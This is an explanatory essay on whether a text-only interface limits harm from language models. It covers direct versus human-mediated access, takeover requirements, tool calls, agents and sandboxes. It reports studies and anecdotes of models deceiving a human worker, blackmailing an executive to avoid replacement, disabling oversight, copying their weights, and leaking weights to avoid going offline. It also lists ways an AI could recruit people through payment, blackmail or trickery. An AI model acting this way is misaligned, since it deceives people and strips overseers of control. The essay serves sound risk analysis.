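# Does a text-only interface limit the harm a language model can do?

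## What is a text-only interface, and how can text have effects?

A text-only interface is one in which a language model receives text and returns text for a person to read, with no program acting on the output. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT worked this way when it was released in late 2022. A user typed a question and got an answer, and nothing further happened unless the user acted on it. Some people argue that a system that can only write cannot do catastrophic harm, because it has no connection to missile silos or air traffic control. Others reply that people do have such connections, and that people read what the system writes.

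A language model, in the plain definition of *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), is a computer program that generates continuations of a given piece of text. It does so one token at a time, a token being a common word fragment or symbol. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide to using such models in policymaking, sets out the steps. Software splits the input into tokens and converts each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model processes all the tokens together and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In symbols, given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ so far, it computes

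$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

for each candidate $x_{t+1}$. The software then draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete. After "Once upon a time", the word "there" has a very high probability and will most likely come next. Because of the draw, the same question can get two different answers.

A chatbot is a larger system that contains a language model and manages turn-taking with the user. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly distinguishes a model in isolation from a model embedded in a system that can interact with the world. In both cases, the model itself only produces text, and the effects of that text depend on who or what receives it.

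### One sentence in three places

Suppose a language model writes, "Open spillway gate 3 to 40 per cent." A spillway lets surplus water past a dam. In this example, opening the gate that far on that day would flood a campsite downstream.

Suppose first that nobody reads the sentence. An engineer leaves the model running overnight on a test machine, software writes the output to a log file, and the engineer deletes the file unopened, so the water stays where it is. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has a rule that fits this case, which is that a classification a system never communicates should not count as an action, whereas giving a person information should. But unread text can be read later. If the engineer instead posts the log on a website, strangers may read it, and a developer may collect it as training data for another model.

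Now suppose the woman on duty at the dam has asked a chatbot how to handle the rising reservoir, and the sentence appears on her screen. She might check the water level, call a colleague, laugh, or open the gate. The chatbot has changed what her screen displays and possibly what she believes, but she would have to open the gate herself. Only this arrangement, in which a person reads the text and decides what to do, is a text-only interface.

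Finally, suppose that a program carries out the sentence. The dam's owner has connected the model to the gate controls, and software scans the output for an instruction in an agreed form and starts the motor when it finds one. The woman on duty doesn't have to do anything. A *tool call* is output in a set format that surrounding software carries out as a command, and an *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, taking many steps towards a goal. Text can even control a robot if somebody builds a system to connect the two. *Talking About Large Language Models* describes SayCan, in which a model described simple actions in ordinary language and a physical robot performed them. The model suggested actions without taking account of what the robot's surroundings allowed at that moment, and the rest of the system turned some of those suggestions into movement.

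The words are identical in all three cases, and so is the model. The difference is plumbing.

Whether a system is text-only therefore depends on the particular deployment, and sometimes on one part of it, rather than on the model. The Australian Army Research Centre gives the example of a mobile app from the software company Palantir that soldiers have used in Ukraine. They type questions in ordinary language and read answers curated by a language model. The same platform also lets users build agents, which can write code to run programs or operate websites on a user's behalf. Such an agent may depend on the same underlying technology as the app, but it carries out tasks without a person between the model's output and the action.

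### Direct and human-mediated access

A model has *direct access* to another system when its output can change that system without a person carrying out the step, as with the gate motor. It has *human-mediated access* when it can influence a system through a person who is able to operate the system and who acts on the model's text, as the woman at the panel does.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses "directness of impact" to mean the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use "mediated environments" for those where an AI system can influence the outside world only through human intermediaries. They contrast a program that recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and a program that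 suggests a diagnosis to a physician with one that administers the treatment.

They also try to grade the difference. Their scale of "efficacy" runs from 0 to 5 and combines how much a system can change with where it acts:

| How much the system can change | Simulated environment | Mediated by people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (observation only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 1 | 2 | 3 |
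| A substantial amount | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearly everything | 3 | 4 | 5 |

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system that can change something ranks one level lower if it acts on the physical world through people rather than directly. But a system with sweeping influence over people (4) still ranks above one with slight control over physical things (3). The researchers place the chat-only ChatGPT-3.5 at 2, because its answers can influence human thinking and decisions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3 when it has tools. These ratings are judgements, which the researchers call heuristics. They aren't based on measurements of harm, so the one-level difference doesn't show how much protection people provide.

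Real deployments can also be hard to classify. If the dam's software shows the sentence to the woman on duty, and a program carries out the instruction when she clicks "approve", the model has direct access with a human check, even though the interface looks text-only because she reads the text. If she instead copies a line of code from a chat window and pastes it into the control computer without understanding it, the access is human-mediated, because she carried out the step. The definitions depend on who performs the step, not on how carefully anyone thought about it, so the second arrangement may well be more dangerous.

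A model's text can also have effects through people who aren't following its instructions. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) lists four routes by which the text affects the world: people put it on web pages, ask for plans and carry them out, feed it into other software, and pick up ideas from it that change how they think. Feeding text into other software can give direct access. The other routes pass through people, and someone who picks up a mistaken idea about reservoirs from a chatbot may act on it months later, having forgotten where it came from. The paper also notes that in 2023 there was mostly no quick way for the results of a model's text to come back to the model. A conversation provides a little of this feedback, since the woman at the dam can type that the gate is open and ask what to do next.

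### Operators and critical systems

A *critical system* is one whose misuse or failure could kill many people, such as nuclear forces, air traffic control, a power grid or a large dam. An *operator* is a person authorised to control such a system.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the US nuclear command system as facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems within it. By that description, the operator and the procedures she follows are part of the critical system. Text that reaches her has therefore reached one component, but this falls short of controlling the whole system.

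Most chatbot users do not operate critical systems, so text from an ordinary conversation would usually have to pass through more than one person to reach such a system. For example, a user might write to an engineer, who then persuades a supervisor. But human-mediated access does not strictly require an authorized operator, because a person with a stolen password can also operate a system.

### Three kinds of harm

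Arguments about chatbots often slide between harms that have little in common.

One kind of harm is to users who act on the text. *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a blog post from the months after ChatGPT's release, describes a hypothetical chatbot that urges people to bet all their money on shares of GameStop, a video game retailer, or to cut off a leg. This kind of harm requires a chat window and a user who believes the text, but no critical system.

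Another is harm that a user does to others. Here the model may work exactly as its user wishes, because the user supplies the harmful aim. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the user's ability with assistance as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X),$$

where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI system and $X$ is the external access available to the two together. They give the function no numbers and do not assume that assistance always helps. The formula is useful mainly for what it keeps apart. A text-only interface restricts $X$ to whatever the user can already reach, and does nothing by itself to $C_{\text{AI}}$. The increase over what the user could have done without the model is called *uplift*.

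Catastrophe means harm that kills a great many people or wrecks the institutions they depend on. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recoverable catastrophes from three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They insist that evidence for severe disruption is not yet evidence for any of these three. The blog post, as its title indicates, is about extinction. Its claim that chatbots will not end the human race could be true even if a chatbot contributed to the loss of a city.

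The categories overlap, since two of them sort harms by who is hurt and the third, catastrophe, sorts them by how many people are hurt. A user with a harmful aim might cause a catastrophe. Harm to single users can also add up, because one model may give the same bad advice to a great many people. The categories are still worth separating because evidence about one is weak evidence about another. A chatbot talking a lonely man into ruining himself is good evidence that text can influence a person, but rather weak evidence that it could persuade an air traffic controller with colleagues in the room. Likewise, the guards around a missile silo don't protect someone who asks a chatbot how many tablets to take.

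These harms can occur without a hostile system. The sentence about gate 3 might result from an outdated water-level figure, a vandal's request for a convincing false instruction, or a system pursuing an objective its developers never intended. The campsite floods in every case, but the right precaution differs.

### What the two sides disagree about

The reassuring view, stated in the blog post, is that language models only talk and cannot operate a bank's computers or a robot unless someone builds them to. Häggström (2023), in *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, answers that humans are an excellent alternative for an AI system without robots. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* (If Anyone Builds It) makes the same point about systems far more intelligent than people, which might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

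To show that a text-only model *cannot* cause a catastrophe, someone would have to rule out every way it could. They would have to show that the people between the text and a critical system, along with the procedures around them, reliably stop harmful text from leading to harmful action. They would also have to show that text cannot give someone a dangerous ability that involves no critical system, as in the biology laboratory example. Even then, the claim would be reassuring about the models in use today only if those models are in fact text-only.

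The other side needs to establish only one route, but it must establish every step. The model must produce text good enough for the purpose, the text must reach someone in a position to use it, that person must act on it, the surrounding checks must fail, and the result must be a catastrophe rather than a smaller harm. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, support for one step does not automatically support the rest. For example, an experiment in which people take a chatbot's advice about a minor choice is relevant only to the step where a person acts on the text.

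A weaker claim is that a text-only interface makes catastrophe *less likely*. This holds if removing direct access closes some routes to catastrophe and the remaining routes do not become likely enough to offset the reduction.

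## What does removing direct access prevent, and what does it leave open?

Removing direct access stops software from carrying out a model's text by itself. How much that helps depends on the harm. *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, by the economist Noah Smith, quotes a disaster scenario partly based on ideas from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, several AI systems break into a bank and steal millions of dollars. Posing as a university or a research group, they ask a laboratory to make some proteins, and its staff unknowingly build a deadly bacterium. The systems then pay a stranger to release it.

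With a text-only interface, none of these systems could enter the bank's computers, email the laboratory or pay the stranger. The interface blocks the steps that software performed unseen, but leaves open those that relied on fooling or hiring people, such as the laboratory staff and the stranger. It also removes the stolen money and false identity that made this easy, unless an accomplice supplies them.

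### The reassuring argument

Smith thought that the models of 2023 could do almost none of this. His wider case has four premises.

1. A chatbot only talks, and it talks only when a person prompts it.
2. Nobody would wire a weapon to a chatbot's answers, because that would be an absurd way to run nuclear forces.
3. Command systems already have to withstand reckless people, including zealots, despots and members of cults. If a chatbot could talk somebody into a catastrophe, sooner or later a human would have done so anyway.
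4. A chatbot that gave destructive advice would almost certainly give some on a smaller matter first, and organisations would then be on their guard.

He concluded that language models had no plausible way to end humanity.

Smith imagined an officer with the nuclear launch codes who types "Hey Bing, should I launch the nukes?" and obeys the reply. He argued that anyone that foolish would be more likely to launch without asking. This is a fair point about a reckless officer, but a careful one who can't tell whether a radar warning is real might ask a chatbot to help interpret it, and a wrong answer could change the decision. How much one officer's belief matters depends on the launch procedure. Smith also expected that any AI in control of weapons would be a numerical program rather than a language model, but there is less reason to expect this now that language models can operate other software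 through tool calls.

The premise about command systems treats "withstand" as all or nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a system fails to stop one reckless attempt in 1,000. It would probably never fail in anyone's lifetime if it faced ten attempts a century, but the same system would fail about every two years if it faced ten a week. So it matters whether chatbots would produce more attempts, which Smith's argument doesn't settle. He does seem right about the remedy, because a command system that copes better with human error and delusion is safer whatever caused the delusion.

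Small harms give early warning only if they come before the large ones, somebody traces them to the chatbot, and the people who run dangerous systems hear about them and change what they do. But a rare error in a model might well show up first in a conversation where it matters.

### Smith's later view

About three years later, Smith wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had become a lot more worried about AI catastrophe. He still thinks his argument was right about chatbots, but he had made it about large language models (LLMs) in general, and a chatbot is only one use of an LLM. He had missed that computer code is also a language. Models learned to write it, and developers built agents that produce whole programs with little human help, a practice known as vibe-coding.

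His new fears follow from this. One is that AI-written software will run the world's farm machinery, and that an AI system will then disable it when too few people can still program well enough to repair it. He expects a different company's AI could probably fix the damage. He worries more about a terrorist who gets around a model's safeguards and has it design a set of viruses, then write a program that breaks into automated laboratories to make and release them.

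With a text-only interface, the model could not run the program for that terrorist, but he could copy the code from the chat window and run it himself. He would have to paste the error messages back by hand and understand enough to know what had gone wrong. That is a real obstacle, but it shrinks as the model's code improves. Smith's defence of his old argument therefore covers less than it seems to, because the model can get much better while the chat window stays the same. A chatbot from early 2023 may have been harmless both for the reasons he gave and because it wasn't very capable.

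Smith put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilisation at roughly 10 per cent in an interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. A few months earlier he had given 0.1 per cent for extinction, and he thought he might have said 1 per cent for collapse. The new figure doesn't deserve much weight. Smith said he had questioned several AI models, which started at about 1.5 per cent, and had "managed to badger" them up to 10. He also looked at a survey of forecasters whose answers clustered around zero and 10 per cent.

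He still holds the premise about early warning. He told Shapira that it reassures him when agents go off course, partly because the incident alerts AI companies and their regulators. He compared this with fertiliser that can be made into explosives. Anyone could have worked out the danger from basic chemistry, but the US authorities began watching large purchases only after Timothy McVeigh's bombing in Oklahoma City. The example supports him because the authorities did learn, but they learned from an attack that killed well over a hundred people. If the first incident were on the scale of a pandemic, it might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

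### People as the system's hands

Häggström answers the text-window objection by saying that an AI system without robots can use humans, which would require the ability to manipulate people socially. One of his examples comes from a test of OpenAI's GPT-4. Baum (2024) recounts in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* that the model reportedly got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether the request came from a robot, the model replied that it came from a person with impaired vision. Baum calls the incident anecdotal. The worker also had no particular reason to refuse, since solving a puzzle for a stranger is a small favour.

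The book website If Anyone Builds It, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists four ways for an AI system to get outside help: it could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or just ask. A text-only interface limits the first two more than the last two. Payment needs an account the model can use, or a user willing to spend their own money. Blackmail needs a secret and a way to reveal it. Users tell chatbots many secrets, but a model that can only answer the same user has nobody to reveal them to. Tricking people or asking them for help needs only the conversation.

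The site compares such a system to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. The comparison shows that a person without physical access can direct others, but the bosses already had organisations, money and a reputation for violence when they went to prison. A chatbot starts without these advantages, and most of its users want help with ordinary tasks such as writing an email.

Some users do become attached, though. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, partly to replace it with one that flattered people less, large numbers of users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. If Anyone Builds It stresses that nothing in the model was trying to recruit supporters. The site also mentions a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. In both cases, text led many people to act without any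 plan behind it. But complaining to a company or going out for the evening took little effort and was safe, so neither case is much evidence about whether anyone would open a spillway gate.

Readers of Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee's newsletter, debated whether humans are a safe "air gap", a break between a computer and the things it could damage. One reader doubted it, citing the January 6 attack on the US Capitol and Pizzagate, a false conspiracy theory that people had acted on. Another replied that such movements consist mostly of true believers who recruit one another, and wondered whether software could start one from nothing. A third pointed out that he could earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. An AI system could do the same only if it could hold a job and spend its wages, so this is a good argument against giving a model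 a bank account but a weaker one against letting it chat with people.

### What a person in the path adds

The most obvious benefit of removing direct access is delay. Software can act on a tool call at once, but a dam operator has to read the model's text, believe it and walk to the controls. The delay is useful only if something can happen in that time to give her reason to reconsider, such as a gauge changing or a colleague coming in. In an emergency she may not have time to wait, and text that falsely announces an emergency can make her hurry.

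A person carrying out a model's instructions can also refuse, unlike a motor the model controls directly. But to refuse for the right reason, they have to recognise the harm. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that workers in Amazon's warehouses already take items off shelves and pack them at a machine's direction. If somebody split a harmful plan into enough ordinary tasks, each worker could help complete it without recognising the harm. And a person who wants the harm can't be expected to refuse.

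A model that has to act through people risks being exposed, because people notice things and talk. Lee relies heavily on this. He imagines a hostile AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers that sets out to build killer robots. The factory needs a permit, local officials want to meet the chief executive, and the staff work out what they are making and report it. The argument is persuasive for projects that need thousands of people over several years, but the risk of exposure does little to prevent a plan that needs only two people in a laboratory or one person at a valve.

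Witnesses can have reasons to keep quiet, too. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a reply to Smith and other sceptics, describes an AI adviser inside an AI company. Its advice is so good that the managers hide its existence from their competitors, so the people best placed to raise the alarm benefit from keeping quiet. The title refers to software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz while feeding its technicians false information, and a witness who sees only false readings has nothing to report. However, the adviser soon hacks into rival companies' systems, so the story goes beyond a text-only interface. One commenter replied that firm human control over dangerous equipment would stop the plot before the AI could kill everyone, though he accepted that an AI might be persuasive enough to defeat that control.

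Removing direct access also limits the scale of harm. A program with direct access can send one command to a thousand dams in a second, while a thousand operators would each have to read the instruction and act on it. This limit is weaker when they all consult the same source. In another example from Understanding AI, drivers control their own cars, but a navigation service such as Google Maps could send large numbers of them anywhere. The limit hardly matters for a harm that spreads by itself, as a virus does, because a few people are enough to start it.

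### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented, and its only purpose is to show how the pieces combine. Suppose that a harmful instruction appears in one conversation in a million. A reader who receives one carries it out one time in 100. Whatever other checks exist, such as an alarm or a colleague, fail one time in 1,000. The chance that a given conversation leads to harm is then

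$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-11}.$$

At $10^9$ conversations a week, or $5.2 \times 10^{10}$ a year, this gives 0.52 expected harmful events a year, or about one every two years. If every reader obeyed, the factor of $10^{-2}$ would disappear and the expected number would rise to 52 a year, or one a week. This is close to direct access with the other checks left in place. The reader's judgement therefore cuts the expected harm by a factor of 100, but only because readers obey 1% of the time. If they obeyed half the time, it would cut the harm by a factor of two.

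Most of these events would not involve critical systems. If operators of those systems have $10^5$ of the weekly conversations, or $5.2 \times 10^6$ a year, the expected number of harmful events from their conversations falls to 0.000052 a year.

That looks very safe, but multiplying the three averages assumes that they are independent. Let $H$ mean that a harmful instruction appears, $A$ that the reader acts on it and $F$ that the other checks fail. The correct formula is

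$$P(H, A, F) = P(H)\,P(A \mid H)\,P(F \mid H, A),$$

where $P(A \mid H)$ is the chance that a reader acts given that *this* reader has received a harmful instruction, and $P(F \mid H, A)$ is the chance that the checks fail in a case where the reader has already been fooled. Either chance can be far above the average.

An attacker could do more harm by targeting particular users. An average obedience of one in 100 could mean that one reader in 100 follows every instruction and the other 99 follow none. Harmful text that reaches readers at random would then reach an obedient one only one time in 100. An attacker who could pick out the obedient readers would succeed with all of them, and the yearly figure across all users would go back up to 52, even with a person still in every path. An attacker could also target operators, for example by planting false instructions in manuals that operators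 paste into a chatbot. The rate of harmful text in their conversations might then be one in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

Adding more checkers also helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three colleagues check the instruction, and each misses one error in ten. If their misses are independent, all three together miss only one error in 1,000. If they all check by asking the same chatbot, they may miss the same errors, and the combined rate is then closer to one in ten.

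For the operators' conversations, the invented figures change as follows. The reader obeys one time in 100 throughout.

| Case | Harmful instruction appears | Other checks fail | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000052 |
| Checkers share an error | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0052 |
| Attacker targets operators | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.052 |
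| Both | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 5.2 |

The last figure is 100,000 times the first, although the operators are just as sceptical in both.

The expected number of failures also doesn't show whether they happen together. An average of one failure a decade could mean one failure every ten years, or 100 failures in one week every thousand years. The second pattern is plausible if one faulty model advises every operator. A power grid that keeps running after losing one station may fail if it loses 100 at once.

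### Does the interface change what a model writes?

The example also assumes that a model produces harmful text equally often whether a person or a program receives it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) describes a relevant experiment in which one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had goals that it could protect only by doing harm. In one scenario, its goal was to avoid going offline for ten minutes, and the harmful action was to send confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to an unauthorized outsider.

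The researchers wrote 94 fictional scenarios of this kind, each in two versions. In one version the model had to describe its next action in a sentence, and in the other it had to act by making a single call to one of five tools. They collected ten responses to each version of each scenario, and a second language model classified each response as a harmful action, a refusal or neither.

The harmful-action rate was .478 for free text and .738 for tool calls. Refusals fell from about 44 per cent of responses with free text to about 13 per cent with tool calls, while the share of responses that were neither harmful actions nor refusals rose slightly. So the higher rate came from responses that would otherwise have been refusals, not from the model reaching a decision more often.

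The prompts that Jaipersaud and Creager print for the two versions differ in more than the form of the response, which they describe as the only difference. The tool version adds a list of tools and the identifiers needed to use them. The free-text version expressly invites the model to refuse or to pass the matter to someone else, whereas the tool version offers these options only as a setting inside one of the five tools. That may partly explain why the model refused less often in the tool version. The researchers checked the second model's sorting against a human's only on a separate set of longer runs, where the two agreed in 25 of 30 cases. The result also comes from just one fairly small model that is well behind the current best.

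In those longer runs, the model used tools throughout in a simulated office mailbox. Its harmful-action rate was .453 when the prompt laid out the facts and named the harmful action as the only way to protect the goal, .254 when the model had to infer the action, and .028 when it also had to find the facts by reading the mail. Tool access alone therefore doesn't produce a high rate. But in the last setting, 84 per cent of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, so the low rate is weak evidence of restraint, and a more capable model might get further.

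Nobody read the free-text answers and decided whether to act on them, so the experiment measures what the model wrote, not the protection a reader provides. Even at face value, the tool-call rate is only about one and a half times the free-text rate, whereas the reader in the invented example made a 100-fold difference.

### What a takeover would require

Smith asked whether a chatbot could end humanity. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, more systematically studied a related question, the risk that language models might take control of the world and use that control catastrophically. He drew seven characteristics that such a system may need from earlier theoretical work, and compared them with what models could do in 2024. He stressed that the seven might be neither necessary nor sufficient. He didn't sort them by interface, but most of them depend on it, as the last column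 of this table shows.

| Characteristic | Baum's observation in 2024 | With a text-only interface |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification: increasing its own abilities | Some success in narrow fields; industry drove most progress | Needs people to supply computing power or run its code |
| Strategising: planning towards distant goals against opposition | Poor, and the most prominent gap | Can plan, but needs people to carry the plan out |
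| Social manipulation: getting people to help, knowingly or not | Some ability, especially at deception | Available through conversation |
| Hacking: exploiting flaws in computer systems | Useful to human hackers, not independent | Needs a person to run the code |
| Technology research: creating new technologies to gain power | Helpful to scientists, but liable to invent facts | Needs people to do the experiments |
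| Economic productivity: earning resources or automating the economy | Promising, but too error-prone to replace everyone | Works only through what users do |
| Dangerous goals: aims that would lead to catastrophe | Unclear | Unaffected |

He combined them in a deliberately simple model,

$$R = P_T(C_1, \dots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7),$$

where $R$ is the risk of a takeover catastrophe, $P_T$ is the probability that the system is able to take over, given the first six characteristics, and $P_K$ is the probability that catastrophe follows if it is able to, given its goals. Baum judged $P_T$ to be low for the models of the time, "perhaps very low". He wouldn't put it at zero, since testers might have missed some abilities, nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires, and a model might deliberately appear less capable than it is.

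The verdict seems reasonable for its time, but several of the observations behind it no longer hold. On planning, Baum cited a test in which GPT-4 had to write sentences that still made sense with their words in reverse order, and it offered "Survive to both need we". By early 2026 Smith was describing agents that carry out programming projects from start to finish. Baum also noted that models could produce text about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources without having such aims. Jaipersaud and Creager review later simulations in which models went beyond such statements, blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement, disabling oversight and trying to copy their own weights elsewhere. These scenarios were staged, and the behaviour still doesn't show what goals, if any, a model has outside them.

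Baum discounted hacking because models served only as tools for human hackers. That reason weakens once an agent can write, run and correct a program without a person at each step. He also observed that the most capable models for research were custom-built ones trained on scientific data, which would be worse at everything else a takeover needs. General-purpose models have since outscored specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, according to a news story that Smith quotes. On intelligence amplification, Baum said he would be much more concerned if existing models did most of the work of developing new ones. Coding agents bring that closer because so much of the work is programming, but using them doesn't by itself mean that models do most of it.

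Baum's most lasting suggestion was that language models might add to the risk mainly as parts of larger systems, in which other software supplied what the models lacked. Three of his examples already existed: a program that played the negotiation game Diplomacy, one that called on a library of other AI models, and one that operated chemistry software.

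## Do today's models still lack access to files and other systems?

The reassuring argument depends on the claim that a language model has no connection to air traffic control and can't even open its own file system. This is still literally true of a language model by itself, but no longer true of many products that contain one, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

### How a tool call works

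In 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, a way to connect ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI wrote that a model's text could contain useful instructions, but that following them required "another process". When a model makes a tool call, the surrounding software is the process that follows the instructions.

Anthropic's documentation for programmers contains a complete example. A user has a short program in a file called primes.py, which should print the prime numbers up to 100 but has a syntax error. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* goes through the repair:

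1. The programmer's software sends the model the user's request for help and tells it that a file-editing tool is available.
2. The model outputs a sentence for the user and a request in a set format. The request gives the name of the tool, the command "view" and the file name.
3. The software finds the request, reads the file from the disk and sends the contents to the model as text with numbered lines.
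4. The model outputs a second request, this time to replace some text. It contains part of line 19 exactly as it stands in the file, and the same part with a colon at the end.
5. The software finds the old text, puts in the new text and saves the file. It then sends the model a message that the replacement succeeded.
6. The model writes an explanation of the missing colon for the user. This contains no further request, so the software stops.

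A model connected to tools has direct access to files, because its output can change a file on disk without anyone typing a command. This is true even though the model itself only receives and produces text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The software controls what the model's requests can do. If the old text appears in three places, or the software has no permission to write to the file, the model gets an error message and can try something else. Anthropic advises programmers to check that each requested file is one the model should reach, and to back up the file before every edit. The tool works just as well without these precautions until something goes wrong. The first version of the tool had an undo command, which Anthropic removed in April 2025.

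The same mechanism works for almost anything a program can do. OpenAI's guide for programmers gives the example of a tool that looks up the weather in Paris, and suggests that another could issue refunds for lost orders. A tool for the spillway gate would need only a name, a gate number and a percentage.

A system that can repeat steps 2 to 5 many times is an agent. Some tools run on the developer's servers, where a single message can trigger several searches or programs before anyone sees a reply. Anthropic limits the number of rounds, but the programmer's software can prompt the model to continue.

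A set format makes tool use more reliable, but it isn't essential. *How tool use works* mentions programmers who write code to extract a decision from a model's ordinary prose, and recommends a tool call instead. In both cases a program acts on the model's text, so anyone who can write a few lines of code can give a text-only model direct access to files and other systems without changing the model.

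### What "its own file system" could mean

Access to files could mean access to the files that hold the model's weights. Running a model uses its weights, but that doesn't let the model read or change those files. None of the products described here is meant to give a model that access, but someone could easily build a system that does. If a person downloads an openly published model, runs it on a laptop and connects it to a tool for running commands, those commands may well be able to copy or delete the weights.

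It could also mean the computer that runs the model, which for a commercial chatbot is usually a server in a data centre. Developers try to block access to this computer too. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes running the model's programs in a container, a walled-off environment with "full isolation" from the host system. This describes how Anthropic designed the container, but doesn't prove that nothing can get out.

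Access to files could also mean a workspace where the model can read and write files for a task. Today's products do provide this. Anthropic's container has 5 GiB of storage and no internet connection, and the model can reach only the workspace directory. There, the model can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the program. A programmer can reuse the same container for up to 30 days, so a file from one request can still be available for a later one.

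A workspace can be a sealed container, but with the text-editing tool it can also be a folder on the user's own computer, while the model runs on a server elsewhere. The model may then have full access to the user's tax returns even if it has no access to the machine it runs on. People who say that a chatbot can't open "its own" files are usually right about the first two meanings, but the third matters most for ordinary harm because it includes the user's files.

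### From plugins to agents

ChatGPT was confined to text for only a few months. OpenAI announced plugins for it on 23 March 2023. In *ChatGPT plugins*, Willison (2023) thought they made ChatGPT much more interesting than an interface to a language model. The first plugins came from companies such as Expedia and Instacart, and OpenAI added a web browser and a code interpreter, which could run programs the model wrote and had temporary disk space.

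The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, the code interpreter had no internet access, and only a small group of users could try any of these early tools at first. Even so, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. Smith's argument about chatbots, from the same year, described the ordinary ChatGPT of the time fairly well, but OpenAI was already changing the product.

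On 22 October 2024, Anthropic (2024) released a test version of "computer use", in which Claude looks at a screen, moves a cursor, clicks and types. Smith had argued that language models couldn't operate other machines unless someone built them to. Computer use makes that much easier to do, because the model can use a program's ordinary screen and buttons instead of a special connection. Someone still has to give the model access to a computer that runs the program.

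OpenAI released web search, file search and computer use as tools for other companies' agents on 11 March 2025. Four months later it added similar abilities to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a virtual computer with browsers and a terminal (a window for typing commands). The agent could plan a meal and buy the ingredients, or summarise a user's Gmail inbox. Users could also have it repeat a task every week. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the terminal had limited network access, whereas the code interpreter of 2023 had none.

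Anthropic announced Cowork, a tool for people who don't write programs, on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that the user chooses a folder and Claude can then read, edit or create files in it, for example to turn a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw this as a shift from conversation to delegating work. InfoQ's *Anthropic announces Claude CoWork* (2026) quoted user reports that Cowork had accidentally "consumed" 11GB of files during testing. Those reports are anecdotal, but a model confined to a chat window can't lose a user's files by itself.

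Chat and agent modes have since merged. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, every conversation now starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's file abilities, with permission, when a task needs them. A conversation can therefore start as text-only and gain direct access to files partway through.

This makes it hard to count how many deployed models are still confined to text. Many uses still involve only text, and Anthropic advises programmers to skip tools for translation, summaries or general-knowledge questions. But whether a particular chatbot is text-only depends on its current settings, which have to be checked.

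Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a more useful set of questions: where a system operates and for what purpose, what means it has of affecting the world, and what it has permission to do with them. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. They also warn that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. This is a prediction, but it points to a weakness in relying on a text-only interface. If a user can switch on direct access during a conversation, the model's text or the user's impatience could lead them to do so, and the interface would no longer be text-only.

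### Who checks what an agent does?

Even when a model has direct access, a person may still have to approve each action. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before buying anything and to refuse bank transfers, and required users to watch while it sent an email. The first two safeguards work only if the training did, because a user can't approve a purchase the model never asks about.

Limits that the surrounding software enforces don't depend on the model in this way. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The user decides in advance which files and internet domains the agent's commands can access, and the operating system blocks everything else. Anthropic says an agent needs both file and network limits because, if an attacker took it over, it could use unrestricted network access to send out private files or unrestricted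 file access to escape the network limits.

This arrangement is meant to let most commands run without a person approving them. Claude Code also has a setting under which it acts without asking first, and Anthropic says to use it only inside an isolated environment. The person sets a boundary once instead of judging every action. That may well be safer than asking someone to click "approve" 200 times in an afternoon, but it removes the pause before each action when they might have noticed a problem.

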